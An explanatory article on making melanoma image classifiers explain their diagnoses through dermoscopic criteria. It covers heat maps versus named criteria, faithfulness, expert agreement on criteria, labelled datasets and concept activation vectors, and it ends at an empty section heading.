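# Explaining melanoma classifiers by dermoscopic criteria

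## What it means to explain a melanoma classifier by dermoscopic criteria

Melanoma causes most skin cancer deaths, and early melanoma can look very much like a nevus, an ordinary benign mole. Dermatologists tell the two apart with dermoscopy. They examine the lesion through a magnifying, specially lit lens that shows structures invisible to the naked eye, and they look for named signs, called dermoscopic criteria, such as irregular streaks at the margin or an atypical pigment network. Neural networks now make the same distinction from dermoscopic photographs, and in many published comparisons they do so as well as specialists, but an ordinary network gives no reasons for its diagnosis. A criteria-based explanation gives reasons in dermatologists' own terms by listing the criteria the system detected in the lesion and usually marking where they are. The listed criteria must be present in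 the lesion, and the classifier must also have used them to reach its diagnosis, since a list can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other.

### The task and how to score it

In most of the research, a person or a model classifies a single dermoscopic image as melanoma or nevus, which is a narrower task than the clinic sets. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built and tested an explainable classifier for this task at the German Cancer Research Center. In a companion post of the same title on Springer Nature's community site, one of the team explains that cutting out a harmless nevus is a small inconvenience on most parts of the body, but a melanoma that has already grown into the skin often needs more than excision, and treatment may come too late.

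A typical melanoma classifier outputs a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns that score into a diagnosis. The score resembles a probability, but raw network outputs tend to be too high even when the prediction is wrong, so developers have to rescale them before showing them to doctors. With or without rescaling, a doctor can't tell from a score of 0.91 what in the image produced it.

Researchers mostly grade these classifiers by balanced accuracy, because plain accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. Melanomas made up about 22% of the lesions on which Chanda and colleagues trained their system. If 20 of 100 lesions are melanomas and 80 are nevi, a program that labels every lesion a nevus is right 80% of the time but misses every cancer. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity, the share of melanomas caught, and specificity, the share of nevi correctly labelled benign.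 That program has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss. A classifier that catches 15 of the 20 melanomas (75%) and correctly labels 68 of the 80 nevi (85%) has a balanced accuracy of 80%. The measure gives the two error rates equal weight, although a patient might not.

A classifier can also perform well for the wrong reasons. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which surgical skin markings raised a certified network's melanoma scores and cut its specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%. Among 100 nevi, that would raise the number of false alarms from about 16 to about 54. The paper also describes an audit by DeGrave and colleagues of five dermatology classifiers. These classifiers used the pigmentation patterns inside the lesion,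 as dermatologists do, but also the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. A doctor who sees only the diagnosis cannot tell that a classifier used such features.

### A heat map and a criterion on the same lesion

A classifier might be given a photograph of a brown lesion that is darker towards the lower left, where a few irregular streaks run out from the margin. The end of a ruler lies across the same corner of the photograph. The classifier outputs a score of 0.91 for melanoma.

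The most familiar explanation of that output is a heat map, and the most familiar way to make one is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017. Grad-CAM uses the network's final convolutional layer, which represents the image as a stack of small grids. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern is present in each part of the image. For each value in a grid, Grad-CAM computes the gradient, which is how much the melanoma score would change if that value rose slightly. It averages the gradients into one weight per grid, adds the weighted grids together, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result to the size of the image. The resolution is low because the grids are small. In ResNet50, which Chanda and colleagues used, a 224 by 224 pixel image is reduced to a 7 by 7 grid at that layer, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. On the imagined lesion, the map would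 show a red patch over the lower left.

A criteria-based explanation of the same diagnosis would read "irregular streaks", with an outline around the lower left margin. The heat map shows where the network responded, whereas the criterion is a claim about what is there, which a dermatologist can reject if the structures are not streaks or are regular ones. Paccotacya-Yanque, Bissoto and Avila (2024), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared four heat-map methods and three concept-based ones on a single melanoma classifier, and complained that the heat maps amounted to "the classifier predicts the melanoma class because there is a skin lesion". A highlighted region does not show how the network used it, so a viewer cannot predict how the classifier would respond to a slightly different lesion.

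One display can combine the two forms. The system of Chanda and colleagues prints the name of each criterion and uses Grad-CAM to draw a polygon around its location. The dermatologists who advised them had found the usual rainbow overlay tedious because it hid the lesion and forced them to switch between two images.

A second distinction is how the explanation is produced. Researchers compute a post hoc explanation for a classifier that was not trained to explain itself; Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps, is the standard case when applied to an ordinary network. A built-in explanation (many papers write "inherently interpretable") comes from a classifier designed so that people can follow how it works. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts the criteria and then computes the diagnosis from those predictions alone. Post hoc explanations can also use clinical criteria. For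 example, researchers can search a trained network's internal activations for a direction, called a concept activation vector, that separates images with streaks from images without them.

### The confirmation-bias argument

The best-known objection to heat maps in medicine is about how people interpret them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin raised it in 2019 while arguing against post hoc explanation in high-stakes decisions, and Chanda and colleagues apply it to dermoscopy with an example much like the lesion above. In their example, the map highlights the lower left. The dermatologist expects a diagnostically relevant sign there, looks more closely, finds streaks and concludes that the network based its diagnosis on them.

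The map does not support the last step. According to the companion post, the viewer has assumed that the highlighted region contains a relevant feature and that the network relied on that feature alone. The ruler lies in the same red patch, and the map could look the same if the ruler had raised the score. If the patch contains no recognisable sign, the viewer has to guess. Chanda and colleagues call this the interpretability gap, and the problem is that the viewer fills it from her own knowledge. An experienced dermatologist would probably fill it most easily, because she knows more signs to look for.

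The argument does not apply to heat maps used for debugging, where a developer wants to know whether the highlighted area keeps falling on rulers. Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues found maps that landed on patches, gel bubbles and ruler marks, and treated this as useful evidence of bias in their classifier. The argument also relies on a claim about how people are likely to reason, which Chanda and colleagues did not test, because no phase of their reader study showed dermatologists a heat map alone. Ghassemi and colleagues, whom they discuss, share the distrust of current explanations but conclude that developers should validate classifiers thoroughly and leave the explanations out. Chanda and colleagues reply that validation is necessary but that doctors still need a way to judge each suggestion.

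Naming a criterion removes the first assumption, because the system now identifies a particular sign that the dermatologist can look for. The second assumption remains. If the display reads "irregular streaks" and she sees streaks, she will naturally assume that they produced the diagnosis, when the ruler may have produced it. A concept bottleneck model rules this out for its final step, which uses only the criterion scores, but the ruler may have raised the score for streaks. Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues raise a related worry about a method that translates a trained network into a decision tree over known criteria. Because the tree can use only human concepts, it can hide a spurious cue and make a faulty network look sound. The case against heat maps is therefore a good reason to prefer criteria, but it is not evidence that any given list of criteria is correct.

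### Faithfulness and plausibility, confidence and trust

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the classifier used to reach its output. Plausibility is how right the explanation looks to an expert, whether or not it is faithful. Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues call faithfulness "fidelity" and use a related term, "meaningfulness", for explanations that users can understand and fit to what they already know.

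An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful. Rahman and colleagues point to earlier work in which some saliency maps (heat maps of pixel importance) stayed the same after researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. Because random weights contain nothing learned about melanoma, a map that stays the same cannot reflect what the trained network learned, even if it neatly covers the lesion. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible, such as a map that highlights a ruler in the image when the ruler did drive the score. A dermatologist would dismiss this map as nonsense, although it would be very useful to her because it shows that the classifier relied on the ruler.

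Published measurements often assess plausibility, though their names suggest more. The *EnsembleSkinNet* paper reports an "Explainability Accuracy" of 93.6% for a skin-cancer classifier with Grad-CAM maps. This is the share of images in which the map and the dermatologists' lesion outline overlapped by at least 70% of their combined area. A network that used some irrelevant property of the lesion's interior could pass that test. Measuring faithfulness requires changing the image or the classifier, for instance by scrambling the highlighted pixels and recording how much the output changes. An easier check is to compare explanation methods with one another. When Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues did this for confident, correct predictions, the methods gave different explanations of the same outputs, so they cannot all have been fully faithful.

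Confidence is a clinician's rating of how sure she is of her own diagnosis, and trust is her rating of how much she trusts the classifier's. Chanda and colleagues collected both for each image on scales from 1 to 10. A specialist who is certain that a lesion is a melanoma when the classifier's output is "nevus" might enter 9 for confidence and 2 for trust. A trainee who has seen few melanomas on the sole of the foot might enter 4 for confidence and 8 for trust when she assesses a lesion there. In papers, "confidence" can also mean a classifier's output score, which is a different quantity.

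Ratings of confidence and trust don't measure whether a diagnosis is correct, and a plausible explanation could raise both without being faithful to the classifier. In the 2024 study, explanations raised confidence and trust but brought no significant gain in accuracy over AI support that gave only a diagnosis. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), however, reported a gain of 2.8 percentage points in balanced accuracy in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*.

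### How common criteria-based explanations are

Explanations by dermoscopic criteria are a minority, though the reviews count different things. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in skin cancer recognition*, Hauser, Kurz and colleagues (2022) found 37 papers published between January 2017 and October 2021 that applied explanation methods to skin cancer. Of these, 19 ran an existing method on their own classifier, and only three evaluated the performance and confidence of people who used an explained system. Chanda and colleagues (2024) report that 27 of the review's 29 dermoscopic studies used post hoc methods. Of those 27, seven retrieved similar images from a database, seven used class activation mapping (the forerunner of Grad-CAM) and five used Grad-CAM.

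That leaves two studies with built-in explanations, and even this count is generous because both used concept activation vectors or a variant, which can also serve as a post hoc tool. Both studies described what the network had learned across a whole dataset, so neither gave a dermatologist reasons for the diagnosis of a single lesion.

Allen, Yawson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, sorted papers from 2019 to 2024 by what the user sees. Of 26 papers on explained AI for skin cancer, 17 offered explanations based on images, seven of them with Grad-CAM, and eight offered text built on concepts familiar to dermatologists. (The paper has "8 of 27" here, apparently by mistake.) The count of eight overstates how many used dermoscopic concepts, because one of those papers deals with microscope slides of tissue and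 another with photographs of non-cancerous skin conditions. Allen and colleagues single out four of the 26 for using clinical concepts to tailor explanations to clinicians. The categories also overlap. For example, Ilyosbekov (2025), in *MelanomaNet*, combines heat maps, automatically extracted clinical criteria and concept activation vectors in one system.

For dermoscopy alone, Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues found 42 studies from 2020 to 2023, of which 32 used heat maps or similar pixel-based methods. Only nine measured the quality of their explanations numerically, most often by overlap with the lesion outline, which again measures plausibility. Post hoc methods are also the most common kind in cancer imaging as a whole. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a review of 371 studies across all cancers, classed 82.2% as post hoc, 5.7% as inherently transparent and the rest as hybrids.

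Chanda and colleagues attribute the imbalance largely to the work each method requires. Grad-CAM is available in software libraries and needs no expert labels, whereas a classifier that predicts criteria must be trained on images that dermatologists have already labeled with the criteria present.

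## Choosing the criteria and getting images labelled

Developers must choose a list of criteria before they can have images labelled. Dermatologists have published several lists for their own use, which have much in common. But they often disagree about which of the listed signs a given lesion shows, and these disagreements end up in the training labels.

### The main criteria

Many criteria have an orderly form that points to a nevus and a disorderly form that points to melanoma. A pigment network is a mesh of brown lines around paler holes. If the lines are even in width and spacing, the network is typical and suggests a nevus. *Dermoscopy of early melanomas*, for which 106 dermatologists from 14 European countries assessed images, defines an atypical network as one whose lines vary in colour, thickness and spacing, with an uneven distribution and some grey. It defines irregular streaks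 as brown to black lines or finger-like pseudopods at the edge of the lesion that vary in length and thickness and do not join the lines of the network. Chanda and colleagues list streaks on part of the margin as a melanoma criterion and streaks around the whole margin as a nevus criterion.

Dots and globules are round or oval spots, usually brown or black, and globules are the larger of the two. Spots of similar size in an even arrangement suggest a nevus, whereas mixed sizes in an uneven arrangement suggest melanoma. A blue-whitish veil, which is a structureless blue patch under a whitish haze, also suggests melanoma. Regression structures suggest melanoma too, and appear where part of a lesion has disappeared. They are white, scar-like areas or fine blue-grey specks called peppering, and where the white and the blue coincide they can be almost impossible to tell from a veil. Comma-shaped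 blood vessels suggest a nevus, and vessels of several different shapes in one lesion (polymorphous vessels) suggest melanoma.

No single dermoscopic criterion is enough to diagnose melanoma. In *Validity and Reliability of Dermoscopic Criteria Used to Differentiate Nevi From Melanoma*, Carrera, Marchetti and colleagues (2016) collected evaluations of 477 lesions from 130 participants, just over half of them dermatologists. The participants reported a blue-whitish veil in 35% of their evaluations of melanomas, but also in 19% of their evaluations of nevi. The odds of melanoma were 537 to 759 when they reported a veil and 1,004 to 3,305 when they did not, which gives an odds ratio of 2.3. Comma vessels had an odds ratio of 0.4, so melanoma was less likely when participants reported them. Irregular brown globules had an odds ratio of 1.1, too close to 1 to show an association. Marked architectural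 disorder had the highest odds ratio, 6.6, but it is a judgement about the whole lesion, so nobody can outline it in one part of the lesion.

### From criteria to a diagnosis

The seven-point checklist reaches a diagnosis by adding up points, with 2 for each of three major criteria and 1 for each of four minor criteria. *The Many Roles of Dermoscopy in Melanoma Detection* uses a version in which a total of 3 or more means melanoma and a lower total means nevus. The points are based on odds ratios from the lesions the checklist's developers studied. Carrera and colleagues later obtained considerably lower odds ratios.

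| Checklist criterion | Points | Odds ratio when developed | Odds ratio in Carrera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 2 | 5.2 | 2.8 (against typical network) |
| Blue-whitish veil | 2 | 11.1 | 2.3 |
| Atypical vessels | 2 | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| Irregular streaks | 1 | 3.0 | 1.5 (any streaks) |
| Irregular pigmentation | 1 | 4.9 | 1.9 (irregular blotch) |
| Irregular dots or globules | 1 | 2.9 | 1.1 to 2.2, depending on colour |
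| Regression structures | 1 | 3.9 | 2.0 |

Suppose the brown lesion from the previous section, with its dark area and irregular streaks at the lower left, also has a pigment network. The streaks score 1 point, and the off-centre dark area scores 1 for irregular pigmentation. The total of 2 is below the threshold of 3, so the lesion is classified as a nevus. If a dermatologist finds the network atypical, the total rises to 4 and the same lesion is classified as a melanoma. According to dermoscopedia's *The seven-point checklist & melanoma incognito*, some melanomas have only one prominent feature. The threshold can miss these, because even a major criterion scores only 2 points.

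The ABCD rule relies more on the lesion's overall organisation. Its score is 1.3A + 0.1B + 0.5C + 0.5D, where A is the number of axes, out of two, across which the lesion is asymmetric, B is the number of eighths of the border that end abruptly, C is the number of colours, and D is the number of types of structure. If the imagined lesion is asymmetric across both axes, ends abruptly in two eighths of its border, and has two colours and two structures (network and streaks), it scores 2.6 + 0.2 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 4.8, just above the cut-off of 4.75 that Carrera and colleagues used. If it is asymmetric across only one axis, it scores 3.5, well inside the benign range. An atypical network adds the same amount to the score as a typical one, because the rule counts either as one structure.

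Experts mostly use neither sum. Half the participants in the 2016 study preferred pattern analysis, in which a dermatologist weighs all the visible features together to form an overall impression. *Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions* (Argenziano, Soyer and colleagues, 2003), the report of an internet consensus meeting, compared pattern analysis with three scoring methods, and pattern analysis performed best. Its positive likelihood ratio was 5.1, meaning that experts diagnosed melanoma 5.1 times as often for melanomas as for benign lesions. The other methods had similar sensitivity but lower specificity.

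Carrera and colleagues found that the checklist and the ABCD rule performed similarly. The checklist had a balanced accuracy of 64% (70.6% sensitivity and 57.5% specificity), and the ABCD rule had a balanced accuracy of 67%. These figures probably understate the accuracy of both methods, because the image set had few ordinary nevi and nobody applied either method to a patient. The researchers calculated the scores themselves from criteria that at least half the participants had marked.

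Developers therefore have no strong reason to pick the checklist for its accuracy, but its format suits an explanation. Each point corresponds to a sign that a system can name and usually outline. By contrast, a count of asymmetric axes has no location, and an overall impression has no parts to list. However, a list of local signs leaves out architectural disorder and asymmetry, which in the 2016 study were among the best predictors of melanoma and among the judgements on which participants agreed most.

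### Metaphoric and descriptive terms

The names used so far are mostly metaphors, such as veil, network and peppering. A rival vocabulary describes geometry instead and builds every pattern from a few elements, such as lines, dots, clods (its word for globules) and structureless areas. Chanda and colleagues drew on pattern analysis for their list and worded it largely in these geometric terms. Their nearest equivalent to an atypical network is "thick reticular or branched lines". The list has no separate entry for a blue-whitish veil. An annotator would probably have to record it as an eccentrically located structureless area, which can be any colour except skin colour, white and grey.

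Descriptive terms let dermatologists record what they see without interpreting it. They can check whether lines are thick without deciding whether the lesion is malignant, whereas calling something "atypical" is already partly a diagnosis. But many dermatologists learned the metaphorical terms and have to translate. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that choosing either vocabulary could alienate some users.

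### How well experts agree

Three studies give agreement coefficients for individual criteria. Carrera and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022) had five dermoscopists in Madrid assess 200 images, half of them melanomas. They reported Fleiss' kappa, for which 0 and 1 have the same meanings.

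In *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features*, Liopyris, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues (2024) tried to give experts the best chance of agreeing. They collected images from leading dermoscopists who were certain that a particular feature was present, and selected 248 to cover 31 features. Twenty experts then marked the features they saw, with five experts per image. The experts did not know the diagnoses and received no definitions.

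| Criterion | Carrera and colleagues, intraclass correlation | Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues, Fleiss' kappa | Liopyris and colleagues, Gwet's AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical network | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Blue-whitish veil | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Regression structures | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.91 (peppering), 0.72 (scar-like areas) |
| Streaks | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.48 (radial streaming), 0.22 (pseudopods) |
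| Irregular globules | 0.07 to 0.14, depending on colour | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Polymorphous vessels | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Shiny white streaks | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.89 |

The right-hand column looks much better than the others partly because of the statistic it uses. Kappa and Gwet's AC are both calculated as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), but they estimate chance agreement differently. The published values for shiny white streaks are consistent with eight exemplar images with five readers each, where 38 of the 40 votes were "present" and the two dissenting votes fell on different images. In that case, 90% of the pairs of readers would have agreed. Chance agreement under Fleiss' kappa is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, which gives (0.900 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05. Under Gwet's AC it is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, which gives 0.89.

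Kappa is misleading here, since readers who agree nine times out of ten are not doing worse than chance. But the value of 0.89 shows only that experts confirm a feature in images that another expert chose because the feature was obvious. Anyone labelling a large, unselected dataset also needs to know how often experts would report the feature in a lesion that lacks it, which this value does not measure. Even on exemplars, only eight of the 31 features reached excellent agreement, for which Liopyris and colleagues set a threshold of 0.75.

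Much of the disagreement is about adjectives such as "atypical" and "irregular". When Liopyris and colleagues merged the different sorts of pigment network into one category, the experts agreed on its presence every time. They disagreed about whether the network was atypical, a distinction that changed the imagined lesion's classification from nevus to melanoma on the seven-point checklist. In 92 cases, one expert marked an area as atypical network while another marked an overlapping area as typical. The average Dice coefficient for these pairs was 0.53, on a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical areas. Experts disagreed in the same way about whether globules were regular or irregular.

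Agreement on location was even lower. Software divided each image into about 1,000 small patches of similar colour, and the experts selected the patches that showed each feature. They disagreed on 81.5% of the patches that at least one expert had marked. All five experts agreed on 36% of the marked area for typical network, 11% for blue-whitish veil and 3% for atypical network. For ten features, there was no patch that all five selected. The patch boundaries may explain some of the disagreement, because the software drew them along changes in contrast, and a network contains many such changes. There was also little overlap between the criteria that readers chose in the 2024 German study.

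Inexperience cannot explain all of the disagreement between annotators. At the 2003 consensus meeting, experts agreed poorly with one another on most criteria but well to excellently with their own earlier answers, which suggests that each consistently applied their own definition. Cheaper, untrained annotators might be an option for coarse labels. *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* found that an untrained crowd matched experts well on broad categories such as network or vessels. However, those categories omit adjectives such as "atypical", which carry most of the diagnostic information.

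### PH2, derm7pt and the 2024 annotations

For years, researchers who wanted images with labelled criteria had two main public sources. PH2, which a Portuguese group released in 2013, has 200 dermoscopic images, 40 of them melanomas, with labels for network, dots and globules, streaks, regression areas and blue-whitish veil. The larger set, derm7pt, covers about 1,000 lesions and labels each item of the seven-point checklist. Its labels distinguish, for example, an absent, a typical and an atypical network, but they apply to the whole image and do not show where the sign is. Lucieri and colleagues built an earlier system that explains its diagnoses by criteria, and had 1,023 lesions from the two sets for learning those criteria. Chanda and colleagues considered that too few to cover rare types such as blue nevi, or lesions on the face, palms and soles, where different criteria apply.

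They therefore commissioned their own labels for HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 dermoscopic images. They used all 3,611 images of melanomas and nevi with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, covering 1,981 lesions. Fourteen board-certified dermatologists selected criteria from a fixed list and outlined where they saw them. Requiring a biopsy makes the diagnoses reliable, but it also overrepresents suspicious nevi, since doctors tend to remove the ones that worry them.

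The list has ten melanoma criteria and eight nevus criteria. Several apply only to special sites such as the palms and soles, where parallel lines on the skin ridges point to melanoma and parallel lines in the furrows point to a nevus. Most of the nevus criteria describe orderly lesions, such as those with a single pattern in a single colour. One describes an asymmetric mixture of patterns or colours in a lesion without other melanoma criteria. Asymmetry is a warning sign under the ABCD rule, but this list includes it only as a nevus criterion. The last nevus criterion, "melanoma simulator", is for a nevus that looks like a melanoma.

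One dermatologist labelled all 3,611 images. The other 13 labelled between 200 and 300 lesions each, so every lesion had at least two annotators. Having one person label everything keeps the labels consistent, but it also means that every image is labelled using that person's own definitions. Liopyris and colleagues concluded that a single annotator may not be enough to establish the truth about dermoscopic features. A second opinion only helps if the method of combining opinions lets it correct the first.

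Chanda and colleagues took the union of the annotators' labels, so a criterion counted as present if any annotator had selected it. If two annotators each miss 40% of the criteria that are present and select 10% of those that are absent, independently of one another, their union misses 16% of the present criteria and wrongly includes 19% of the absent ones. A union therefore suits subtle signs that people often overlook. However, no annotator can remove a label that a colleague has added, and the training data don't distinguish a criterion selected by one annotator from one selected by all of them.

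Chanda and colleagues report that one annotator chose the label "melanoma simulator" for most of the nevus images. They do not say which annotator, but if they mean most of the nevi in the dataset, it must have been the one who labelled every image. The union rule kept all of those labels, and "melanoma simulator" became the system's most common explanation for a diagnosis of nevus. Many of the dermatologists who later tested the system disagreed with this explanation. It is also nearly circular, because a dermatologist can only call a lesion a simulator after learning that it is not a melanoma.

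The annotators could use the label "melanoma simulator" because Chanda and colleagues had told them every diagnosis. They did this to avoid losing data, since an annotator who mistook a melanoma for a nevus would have given reasons for the wrong answer. But an annotator who has to explain a known diagnosis will look for signs that fit it. Apart from melanoma simulator, the nevus criteria all imply that distinct melanoma features are absent, so annotators could easily have recorded irregular streaks on a nevus as "melanoma simulator" or left them out. Participants in the 2016 study, who marked criteria without making a diagnosis, reported an atypical network in 38% of their evaluations of nevi. If labels follow the diagnosis more closely than the visible signs do, a classifier can learn from them to report criteria that fit a diagnosis it has reached by other means, which makes its explanations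 less faithful.

Carrera and colleagues avoided both problems by asking only which features were present, as did Liopyris and colleagues. Since nobody had to make a diagnosis, no data were lost to misdiagnosis. Liopyris and colleagues also published each expert's marks separately, so later users can combine them by union, majority vote or another rule. They used 20 experts to get five readings for each of 248 images. Five readings of each image that Chanda and colleagues labelled would have meant about 18,000 readings.

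## Reading criteria out of a classifier trained without them

Concept activation vectors let researchers look for dermoscopic criteria inside a classifier trained only on diagnoses. The method can work with a few dozen labelled images per criterion, and it leaves the classifier unchanged.

### From labelled images to a TCAV score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Each layer of a neural network turns an image into a list of numbers called activations. A layer with 1,000 activations places every image at one point in a 1,000-dimensional space. If the network has learned something related to irregular streaks, images with them should lie in a different part of that space from images without them.

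To check this, a researcher chooses a layer, collects images with and without irregular streaks, and records the layer's activations for each image. She then fits a linear classifier to find the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is the unit vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the activations for images with streaks.

She then calculates whether a small step in this direction would raise the melanoma score. For an image with activations a, the answer is the directional derivative

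S = ∇h(a) · v

where v is the concept activation vector and h is the part of the network that computes the melanoma score from the chosen layer. The gradient ∇h(a) lists how much the score changes with each activation. The score here is the logit, the network's raw output before conversion to a value between 0 and 1.

For example, in a layer with only two activations, images with irregular streaks might have average activations of (5, 6), and images without them (2, 2). If both groups scatter equally in all directions, the best boundary is perpendicular to the line between the two averages, so the vector is (3, 4) divided by its length of 5, or (0.6, 0.8). For one melanoma, the gradient is (2, −1), so the derivative is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, and more streak-like activations would raise the melanoma score. For another melanoma, the gradient is (1, −1) and the derivative is −0.2, so more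 streak-like activations would lower the score.

TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", summarises these derivatives for a whole class:

TCAV score = (melanoma images with S > 0) / (all melanoma images)

If the derivative is positive for 80 of 100 melanomas, the TCAV score for streaks is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of each derivative, so 0.001 counts as much as 5.

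A linear classifier will return a vector even if both sets of images are random, so the score needs a significance test. Kim and colleagues repeat the fit, typically 500 times, with different random images as the negative examples, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5. Other researchers compare the scores with those of vectors fitted to random sets. Suppose 20 vectors for streaks have an average score of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 50 random vectors have an average of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The difference of 0.30 is 8.3 times its standard error of 0.036, well above the ratio of about 2 needed for significance at the 5% level. If the streak vectors had averaged 0.55, the ratio would be 1.4 and the difference would not be significant.

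Kim and colleagues also tested the method on a task where they knew roughly what the right answer was. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed in the image, and varied how often the captions were correct. They then measured accuracy on photographs without captions to tell whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. When 50 people tried to judge the same thing from saliency maps, they were right 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. However, captions are easy to tell apart from pictures, while dermoscopic criteria often occur together in the same lesion.

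### Which criteria moved a skin-lesion classifier

*On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (Lucieri, Malik and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to a network that a Brazilian team built for a 2017 competition. The network classifies lesions as melanoma, nevus or seborrheic keratosis, a common benign growth. Lucieri and colleagues took activations from one intermediate layer and fitted vectors separately on the labelled images of derm7pt and PH2. They fitted 20 vectors per criterion on different samples of the images, and 50 random vectors for comparison.

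With derm7pt, every separator detected its criterion better than the random baseline. The TCAV scores mostly matched the textbooks. Typical network, regular streaks, and regular dots and globules pushed the output towards nevus. Atypical network, irregular streaks, irregular dots and globules, regression structures, and blue-whitish veil pushed it away from nevus and towards melanoma.

The vectors from PH2 were weaker, probably because the dataset has so few examples (30 images with streaks and 25 with regression structures). Many separators performed close to the random baseline, and the researchers discarded those with an accuracy below 55%. Among the rest, symmetry pushed the classifier towards nevus, while asymmetry across two axes and the presence of three or more colours pushed it towards melanoma.

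Lucieri and colleagues concluded that the network uses criteria much as dermatologists do. But the same scores could arise if the vectors had captured the diagnosis instead of the criteria. The team fitted the vectors only on melanomas and nevi, and irregular streaks are more common in melanomas, so a separator trained to find streaks can do fairly well by finding melanomas. The resulting vector would push the prediction towards melanoma and away from nevus, as expected from the textbook association between streaks and melanoma. It would also pass the significance test, because a direction that separates melanomas from nevi is not random.

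The results for seborrheic keratosis are consistent with this explanation, since most of the criteria that pushed the classifier towards melanoma also pushed it towards seborrheic keratosis. Lucieri and colleagues point out that seborrheic keratoses can have network-like structures, dots and blue-grey areas, which may account for some of the overlap. But vectors that mainly encoded "not a nevus" would produce the same pattern.

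### From a whole dataset to one lesion

TCAV scores apply to whole classes of images. Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2022) built *ExAID* to explain the classification of single lesions with text and maps. They trained a new network to distinguish melanomas from nevi. For each criterion, they fitted 200 separators on derm7pt and PH2 together and averaged their directions into one vector.

For a new lesion, ExAID calculates how far the activations lie on the criterion's side of the boundary and grades the evidence as absent, moderate or strong, using thresholds from the training images. If the derivative is positive, meaning that a step towards the criterion would raise the score of the predicted class, the explanatory sentence gives the criterion as support. Otherwise, it lists the criterion after the word "despite". For the brown lesion from the earlier sections, the text might give streaks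 as evidence for melanoma. If the network had predicted a nevus, the text might report a nevus despite streaks.

ExAID makes the map by blurring one patch of the image after another and recording how much the criterion's score changes. A map for streaks therefore shows which parts of the image affected the streaks score, but not which parts produced the diagnosis.

The network reached an AUC of 0.91 on its test images from ISIC 2019 and 0.85 on those from derm7pt. The AUC is the probability that a random melanoma gets a higher score than a random nevus. Detection of the criteria was less accurate. The table gives macro F1 scores, which average how well the system identifies images with and without a criterion. Random guessing would score about 50% or a little less.

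| Criterion | derm7pt and PH2 test images | ISIC 2016 | ISIC 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment network | 78.7% | – | 50.4% |
| Blue-whitish veil | 71.7% | – | – |
| Streaks | 70.9% | 56.5% | 51.8% |
| Dots and globules | 63.1% | 53.0% | – |
| Regression structures | 59.4% | – | – |

On images from other collections, ExAID did little better than chance. Lucieri and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in how annotators labelled the collections, and partly to image artefacts. ExAID's maps sometimes matched the experts' outlines well but usually highlighted somewhat different areas, and some had scattered spots outside the lesion. The researchers chose the cut-off for each map by hand, and no medical experts had yet evaluated the explanations.

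In one example, the network wrongly classified a melanoma as a nevus, but the text correctly listed streaks, irregular dots and globules, and a blue-whitish veil after the word "despite". Lucieri and colleagues argue that such a list would prompt a doctor to look again. This is useful even if the explanation isn't faithful, because the criterion scores act as a second reading of the image. The example also shows that the network can represent the signs of melanoma and still diagnose a nevus.

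MelanomaNet, which Ilyosbekov published in December 2025, applies concept vectors to a network that distinguishes eight kinds of lesion. Its four concepts are asymmetry, irregular border, multiple colours and large diameter, so it has no vectors for structures such as streaks or veils. For one melanoma, large diameter (+5.32) supports the diagnosis, while asymmetry (−2.77), multiple colours (−0.74) and irregular border (−0.33) oppose it. A separate module had counted six colours in the lesion and flagged them as a warning sign. A dermatologist would struggle to interpret multiple colours as evidence against melanoma.

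The numbers may not be specific to that lesion. Ilyosbekov fitted the vectors on the network's last set of features, which are followed only by a single linear layer and dropout, which is normally off at prediction time. The gradient of the melanoma logit with respect to those features is then the same list of weights for every image. Rahman and colleagues found that TCAV scores at this point in two similar networks were always exactly 0 or 1, because either every image had a positive derivative or none did. Ilyosbekov does not explain how the displayed values were calculated, but if they are derivatives of the logit, every lesion classified as melanoma would get the same four numbers. Ilyosbekov reports no user study and acknowledges that the explanations cannot guarantee that the network follows clinical logic.

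*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) extends the method to these models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. A vision-language model labels the example images, and the derivative measures how a step along the concept vector changes the log-probability of an answer such as "malignant". Labelling the images with a model saves the cost of expert labels, but any mistakes that model makes end up in the vectors.

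### Decodable criteria and used criteria

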